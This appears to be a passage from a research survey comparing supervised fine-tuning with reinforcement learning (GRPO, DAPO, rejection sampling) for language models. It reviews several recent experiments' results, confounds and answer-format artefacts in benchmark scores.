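Both methods used the same 50,000 examples, but RL needed far more compute. The model generated 32 videos for each of 32 puzzles in each of 2,200 steps, or about 2.25 million videos in total, which took 128 GPUs about five days. The run with the judge took about eight days for the same number of steps, but its final performance was about the same as SFT's. The judge often missed changes in the background colour, for example, and training temporarily made the backgrounds greyer. RL's advantage over more SFT therefore depended on an accurate verifier.

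### A task that demonstrations nearly solved

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) found that RL added almost nothing to SFT on the task of diagnosing failed training runs. Each problem gives a faulty configuration with excerpts from the logs, and the model must name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. A program checks each part and gives partial credit. The SFT demonstrations were 1,200 structured answers rather than long chains of thought, and they were always correct because they came from the program that generated the problems.

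In a pilot with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one pass of SFT raised the average score on hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO without SFT gave 0.314. Sagtani and Garg then changed the main question to what RL adds after SFT, and committed to a written analysis plan before the full experiment, in which they ran two passes of SFT and 60 steps of GRPO.

| Training | Hard tasks | Altered tasks |
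|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| RL only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The altered tasks use wordings and variants that didn't appear in training. On the types of task chosen for the main analysis, RL after SFT gained 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard set (95 percent interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the altered set (0.02 to 0.68). These intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs, since there was only one run of each kind.

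After SFT, the model still lost 17.2 points on the hard set, so RL had room to improve it. Sagtani and Garg suggest that RL couldn't recover those points because the model kept making the same mistakes. They sampled three answers to each hard task. Of the 160 tasks that the SFT model hadn't fully solved, 95 got the same partial score all three times. If all eight rollouts in a GRPO group miss the same part, they earn equal rewards, so the policy learns nothing from them.

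This probably explains only part of the result. The scores did vary on the other 65 tasks, and groups of eight, sampled at the higher temperature used in training, should vary more often than groups of three. RL also ran for only 60 steps of 16 tasks each, which is less than one pass through the training set and produces 7,680 rollouts. Even Limozin and colleagues' short version used 51,200 rollouts and a learning rate five times as high. Sagtani and Garg limit their conclusion to this amount of training.

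Their results also show how much the apparent value of RL depends on the baseline. On the altered tasks, the full pipeline beat the untrained model by 51.8 points, but SFT alone accounted for 51.5 of them. If a paper reported only the scores before and after the full pipeline, readers could easily credit RL with a gain that came from the demonstrations.

### Model size and the amount of data

RL can learn only from problems that the model sometimes solves, so weaker models should depend more on demonstrations. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four Qwen models that read images and text. The demonstrations came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, and the RL problems came from the same source. The table shows average scores on four visual mathematics benchmarks.

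| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

SFT beat GRPO on the three weaker models, while GRPO was slightly ahead on the strongest, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that RL makes better use of stronger models. Another possible reason is that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had generated some of the demonstrations itself, so it had less to learn from them than the weaker models did. The gain from adding RL to SFT did not increase with model strength. With GRPO it was between 1.6 and 2.5 points for every model, and with DAPO it was largest for the weakest one.

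Yu and colleagues also varied the amount of data and found that SFT on 2,000 examples did about as well as GRPO on 20,000. GRPO kept improving with more data, whereas SFT levelled off. But they ran SFT for six passes through 10,000 examples and only three through 20,000, so the total amount of training was the same. Given the evidence that repetition helps SFT, it may have levelled off because of this choice. They also ran SFT in LLaMA-Factory, which Limozin and colleagues list as having the averaging bug, so their SFT scores may be slightly too low.

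Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, found a sharper change with model size on a different task. They trained small Qwen models to read five solutions by a larger model and give a final answer. Both SFT and RL used problems from GSM8K, and GPT-4.1 Nano wrote the demonstrations for SFT. On five mathematics benchmarks, SFT averaged 51.2 and RL 49.8 with 0.5 billion parameters. SFT led by 0.7 points at 1.5 billion, but at 3 billion it averaged 48.1 and RL 55.2.

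The large gap at 3 billion parameters exists partly because SFT did worse as the model grew. The SFT model of that size scored below 49.7, the score from a simple majority vote over the five solutions. Qi and colleagues trained it for a single pass at a fifth of the smallest model's learning rate, so it may have been undertrained, like SRFT's baseline. In a separate test with more RL data, SFT before RL usually lowered the score by 1 or 2 points compared with RL alone. The task may explain this, because the models trained with RL wrote almost no reasoning and mostly picked one of the answers they had read, so they had little to learn from demonstrations of reasoning.

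*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) predicts a similar dependence on the starting model. With little compute, SFT alone beats RL alone, because RL starts on a plateau where the model earns almost no reward. SFT gets the model past the plateau, so the best plan combines the two, and better pretraining raises the best share of compute for RL. But for a given starting model, a larger finetuning budget shifts the best split towards SFT. Errors in the training labels make SFT less effective, so Sagtani and Garg's perfect demonstrations were close to the best case for SFT.

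## Supervised finetuning on the model's own answers, compared with reinforcement learning

SFT can use correct solutions that the model wrote itself, selected with an answer key, so it doesn't need demonstrations from a stronger model. If SFT on those solutions did as well as RL, the reward would be useful mainly for choosing data. Two experiments from late 2026 gave different results. Hou and colleagues found that SFT matched RL, even outside the training subject, once it used as many solutions as RL had, but the best solutions came from a model already trained with RL. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, sampled the solutions from the untrained model, and RL scored 10.9 points higher than SFT. Earlier work suggests that RL gains more from sampling repeatedly from an improving model than from learning from wrong answers.

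### The claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. RL and further SFT started from the same finetuned model. The table shows the percentage of card problems solved and of navigation steps taken correctly under the new rules.

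| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL's gains on the card game are small, and its contrast with SFT comes mostly from SFT's losses. On the navigation task, the SFT model probably fell from 80.8 to 1.3 percent because it kept giving compass directions, the only kind it had practised, rather than because it forgot how to navigate.

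In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how training only on mathematics affects a model's performance on other tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base either with RL (GRPO) or with SFT on correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. On four mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 27.7 to 53.8 with RL and to 49.8 with SFT. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, RL raised the average from 45.7 to 53.2, while SFT lowered it to 21.1.

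Here too, some of the SFT scores are suspiciously low. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a text contains invented facts, so guessing should score about 50 percent, but the SFT model scored 2.3. The scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in most of the model's responses.

Huan and colleagues attribute the losses to how far SFT moves a model from its starting point. SFT did change the model's token probabilities more than RL did, and on mathematics it also changed the internal activations more, by 19.2 on their scale compared with 8.5 for RL. But on the tests that need little reasoning, where the scores differ most, the activation changes were nearly equal, at 38.2 for SFT and 36.9 for RL. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL after SFT can repair some of the damage, but not all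 of it if the SFT has badly overfitted.

### Matching the number of solutions

Hou and colleagues tested whether RL does better on other subjects because it trains on more solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics questions, and the RL run used each question about once. RL raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 42.7 to 50.9. It also raised the average on twelve other tests, covering subjects such as science, planning and common sense, from 33.8 to 43.8.

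SFT on one correct solution per question matched RL in mathematics. It averaged 51.3 when the RL-trained model wrote the solutions and 50.3 when Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, wrote them. On the other tests, it averaged only 38.7 and 34.9, respectively.

Hou and colleagues then changed the size of the SFT dataset in three steps:

- They kept only questions that the policy had solved at least once during RL, which left about 10,000 examples. The model did about as well in mathematics as before and better on the other tests, despite having less data. Hou and colleagues suggest that solutions to questions beyond the model's reach may do harm.
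- They gave each question as many correct solutions as RL had found for it, about 39,000 in total. The average on the other tests rose to slightly below RL's.
- They added about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers, so that SFT used as many rollouts as RL, about 138,000. SFT now did as well as RL.

Hou and colleagues sampled new solutions instead of reusing the rollouts from the RL run, which also let them vary which model generated the solutions. The table shows the average score on the twelve other tests, which was 43.8 for RL.

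| Who wrote the solutions | One correct solution per question | As many rollouts as RL |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT with the right mixture can generalise better than RL, but the two methods look tied in both comparisons. In one, the mixture led by 0.6 points, which is about one standard error when counting only the variation from the choice of test questions, and they didn't repeat the training runs. In the other, with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6 compared with 42.5 for RL.

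The wrong solutions seem to have helped because they gave the model more examples of mostly sound working. Hou and colleagues had two larger Qwen models check a sample of them. One judged the working correct or mostly correct in 91 percent of the sample, and the other in 82 percent. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones left the score almost unchanged, at 43.4. Because SFT trains the model to imitate the wrong solutions, this experiment can't show whether a model benefits from being trained to avoid its mistakes.

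More training alone doesn't explain the improvement either. When Hou and colleagues repeated smaller sets of solutions up to eight times, keeping the amount of training roughly constant, scores outside mathematics fell as the sets shrank. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* reported the opposite for long solutions, so the value of repetition may depend on the solutions or on what the test measures.

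### Low scores that may reflect answer format

RL's largest gain outside mathematics was on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The score rose from 9.2, roughly what guessing would give, to 45.7. But *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 45.0 for the same model without RL. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the report lists 70.4, whereas Hou and colleagues measured 10.9 before RL and 42.9 after.

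Qwen's developers put five worked examples in the prompt for MMLU-Pro and three for BIG-Bench Hard. These examples also show the model how to write its answer. Hou and colleagues used a chat template, which Wu and colleagues found can sharply lower the scores of Qwen's base models in mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, RL probably taught the model to answer in a form that the scoring program could read, and may have added little else.

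SFT could have the opposite effect. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per question, the model scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of it, both far below chance. These two tests account for almost three quarters of the gap in average score between that model and the one trained with RL. The table shows the averages without them.

| Training | Twelve tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
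|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's solutions | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | 34.9 | 41.7 |

On the remaining ten tests, SFT with one solution per question comes within 0.2 points of RL when it uses the best mixture. Picking that mixture by its test scores slightly overstates SFT's result, but SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions alone is still only 1.5 points behind. The slogan that SFT memorizes therefore depends heavily on tests where the model may have failed to present its answer properly. The same problem makes the matching experiment harder to interpret, because Hou and colleagues report only averages for the larger datasets. Much of the rise from 38.7 to 43.7 could also have come from MMLU-Pro.

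A model that stops answering in the requested form is still less useful. Huan and colleagues' SFT model fell from 69.2 to 42.3 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. But this failure differs from losing the ability to reason, and a few examples in the prompt might fix it.

### Solutions from a model that had already been through RL

Hou and colleagues' results don't show a way to avoid RL. The datasets with which SFT matched RL for Qwen2.5-7B came entirely or mostly from the RL-trained model, so this approach required a full RL run, another large round of sampling and then SFT. With the same number of rollouts from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT scored 7.1 points below RL. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the gap was 2.8 points.

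The experiment does show that once RL has found good solutions, finetuning the original model on a fixed set of them gives it most of the benefit without any reward. Hou and colleagues think larger sets work better because they contain more of the rare solution methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, such as modular arithmetic or symmetry. The RL-trained model's solutions covered 101 methods with one solution per question and 132 with eight. But a method counted as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times as large would cover more methods even if their proportions stayed the same.

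They also removed solutions that used rare methods before SFT. The resulting model used rare methods in 40 correct responses on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 for a model trained with those solutions. This is better evidence that models learn rare methods from demonstrations, though the counts don't show how much those methods raised the score.

Hou and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified one-layer network. Each question has $K$ right answers, one for each method, and each test question requires a particular method. After SFT, the network answers almost perfectly if that method's share of the demonstrations is at least $1/\log K$, but is right at most half the time if the share is $1/K$ or less. RL succeeds with every method because all right answers earn the same reward. However, the proof assumes that RL optimises the exact average reward, whereas a real policy can't earn a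 reward for a method it never samples.

### GRPO and rejection-sampling finetuning on the same problems

Chaudhry's experiment compares GRPO with rejection-sampling finetuning on Qwen3-4B-Base's own solutions, rather than on demonstrations from an RL-trained model. In each problem, the model has to apply several operations to a range of integers. For example, it might have to take the multiples of 8 from 3 to 51, square them, reverse their digits and report the lower of the two middle values, which is 652. Each problem has a single integer answer, so a program can check it exactly.

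Chaudhry used three sets of problems: 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed problems that the model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. The third set tests an idea from *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text. GRPO learns nothing from groups of answers with equal rewards, so it in effect selects problems of medium difficulty. If this selection explains RL's advantage, SFT on problems selected the same way should produce the same advantage.

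Both methods used the same problems, the same program to check answers and the same limit of 4,352 tokens per response. Both trained only a small set of added weights, with three random seeds for each combination of method and problem set. GRPO sampled 19,200 rollouts over 300 steps. On the easy and mixed sets, rejection sampling drew the same number from the model before this training, 192 per problem, and trained on the correct ones for several passes. On the selected set it drew only 14,016. Chaudhry tuned SFT with 27 trial runs but took GRPO's settings almost unchanged from earlier work, which should favour SFT. SFT used nearly four times as many training tokens as GRPO on the easy set and about a third fewer on the other two.

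Before training, Chaudhry wrote down hypotheses, predictions and a criterion for success. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems for greedy and sampled answers.

| Training | Problems | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| SFT | Easy | 65.9 | 53.5 |
| SFT | Mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 |
| SFT | Selected | 66.9 | 51.2 |
| SFT, three rounds | Selected | 70.1 | 58.5 |
| GRPO | Easy | 74.3 | 70.1 |
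| GRPO | Mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 |
| GRPO | Selected | 77.8 | 76.3 |
| GRPO, format reward | Mixed | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| GRPO, random reward | Mixed | 47.7 | 33.6 |

On the selected problems, GRPO led SFT by 10.9 points with greedy decoding (95 percent interval 6.7 to 15.1). The plan called for both methods to use the same number of rollouts in this comparison, but they didn't. GRPO also led by 8.4 points on the easy set and 9.2 on the mixed set, where the number of rollouts was equal, so extra rollouts can't explain most of the lead. Chaudhry added these last two comparisons after seeing the test results.

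The GRPO models produced longer responses than the SFT models and reached the token limit more often. Even if every cut-off SFT response were counted as right and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong, GRPO would lead by 7.8 points on the selected problems. On a separate set of longer problems, the limit cut off 20 to 55 percent of GRPO responses, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set.

Contrary to the prediction, selecting problems did not help SFT recover most of GRPO's lead. SFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the selected set than on the mixed one, although running the same model on another machine could change a score by 2.3 points. GRPO did about equally well with both sets, possibly because it already makes this selection itself. By the end of training on the mixed set, 61 to 70 percent of groups had equal rewards for all their answers, which gives GRPO no learning signal.

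The control rewards, tested in one run each, show how much of the improvement came from format. Rewarding any complete response with a clearly stated answer raised sampled accuracy by 17.8 points, more than any version of SFT did. On GSM8K, which none of the models trained on, the format reward raised the score from 88.0 to 93.2, and GRPO with correct rewards reached 92.7 to 93.3. The gain on this new task therefore didn't depend on rewarding correct answers, which fits the suspicion about Hou and colleagues' tests. On the counting problems, correct rewards clearly mattered. Random rewards made this model much worse, which they didn't do to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chaudhry made only one update per batch, so clipping couldn't favour likely responses in the way Shao and colleagues propose.

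GRPO also made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. Given 64 attempts, the untrained model solved 98.0 percent of a sample of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved 95.7 to 96.7 percent.

### Hard problems and repeated sampling

Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed set came from hard problems, where it raised accuracy from 29.0 to 58.0 percent, while the SFT models scored between 23.3 and 29.7. One reason may be that Chaudhry's SFT dataset kept every distinct correct solution, so easier problems had more weight. A problem that the model solves seven times in eight contributes about 168 of its 192 samples, while one that it solves once in eight contributes about 24. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 solutions.

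GRPO draws the same number of rollouts from a problem each time it comes up, and gives a rare success a large advantage. Chaudhry suggests limiting the number of solutions per problem in SFT, which would bring it closer to GRPO, but didn't test this. Part of the 10.9-point gap may therefore come from the lack of a limit, which is easy to add, rather than from SFT itself.

Another difference is that SFT never trained on solutions from an improved model. Chaudhry therefore ran three rounds of SFT on the selected problems, sampling from the latest model before each round. This gained 3.2 points over a single round (interval 0.2 to 6.2), or about 30 percent of GRPO's lead. The gain is barely larger than the variation between machines. Three rounds are also far fewer than GRPO's 300, so the experiment can't show how much of the lead sampling afresh at every step would recover.

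### Wrong rollouts when sampling is already fresh

Xiong and colleagues give better evidence on this, because their SFT-like method sampled from the current policy in every iteration. Its best version came within a point of GRPO without using any wrong rollouts, so wrong rollouts seem to add little to final accuracy when the samples come from the current policy.

Wrong rollouts can even do harm if they are used carelessly. Xiong and colleagues also tried Reinforce, a simple policy gradient method. They gave right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, without comparing rewards with a group average. Reinforce scored 53.9 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 24.2 with LLaMA-3.2-3B, compared with 56.1 and 27.6 for training on correct rollouts alone. If all four rollouts for a question are wrong, Reinforce makes them all less probable without directly making any right answer more probable. Such a group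 has no effect under GRPO. When Xiong and colleagues removed questions whose rollouts were all wrong or all right, Reinforce's scores rose to 56.4 and 28.5, about the same as GRPO's. They conclude that GRPO's lead over Reinforce comes mainly from ignoring questions with only wrong rollouts.

A model can learn from wrong rollouts alone. Chaudhry cites a 2025 experiment by Xinyu Zhu and colleagues in which penalising wrong rollouts without rewarding right ones often matched GRPO. Rewarding only right ones raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large $k$. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* describes two forms of SFT that similarly use wrong solutions: RIFT, which gives correct solutions a constant positive weight and wrong ones a constant negative weight, and NFT, which uses the contrast between successful and failed solutions.

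ReFT's much larger lead over online self-training for CodeLLAMA is not clear evidence for wrong rollouts, because only ReFT had a KL penalty.

### Which part of RL each experiment isolates

Xiong and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of wrong rollouts, since both of their methods sample afresh and use clipping. Chaudhry's single round of SFT lacks fresh sampling, wrong rollouts and GRPO's extra weight on hard problems, so the 10.9-point difference measures their combined effect. The three-round version isolates a small part of the effect of fresh sampling. Hou and colleagues vary the number of solutions and who wrote them, but their best data already contains the benefits of an RL run. Their experiment therefore shows that SFT can copy what RL has found, but doesn't test whether SFT could have found it without RL.

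SFT nearly matched RL when its solutions came from the current policy at every iteration or from a model that had finished RL, and fell well behind when they came only from the untrained model. This suggests that fresh sampling is the more important factor, but the experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of problems: Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000, while Chaudhry used at most 100. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improves so easily, even with random rewards, that using it may hide differences between methods. Repeating Chaudhry's experiment with new samples at every step and a limit on solutions per problem would separate the effect of wrong rollouts from the effects of fresh sampling and the weight on hard problems.
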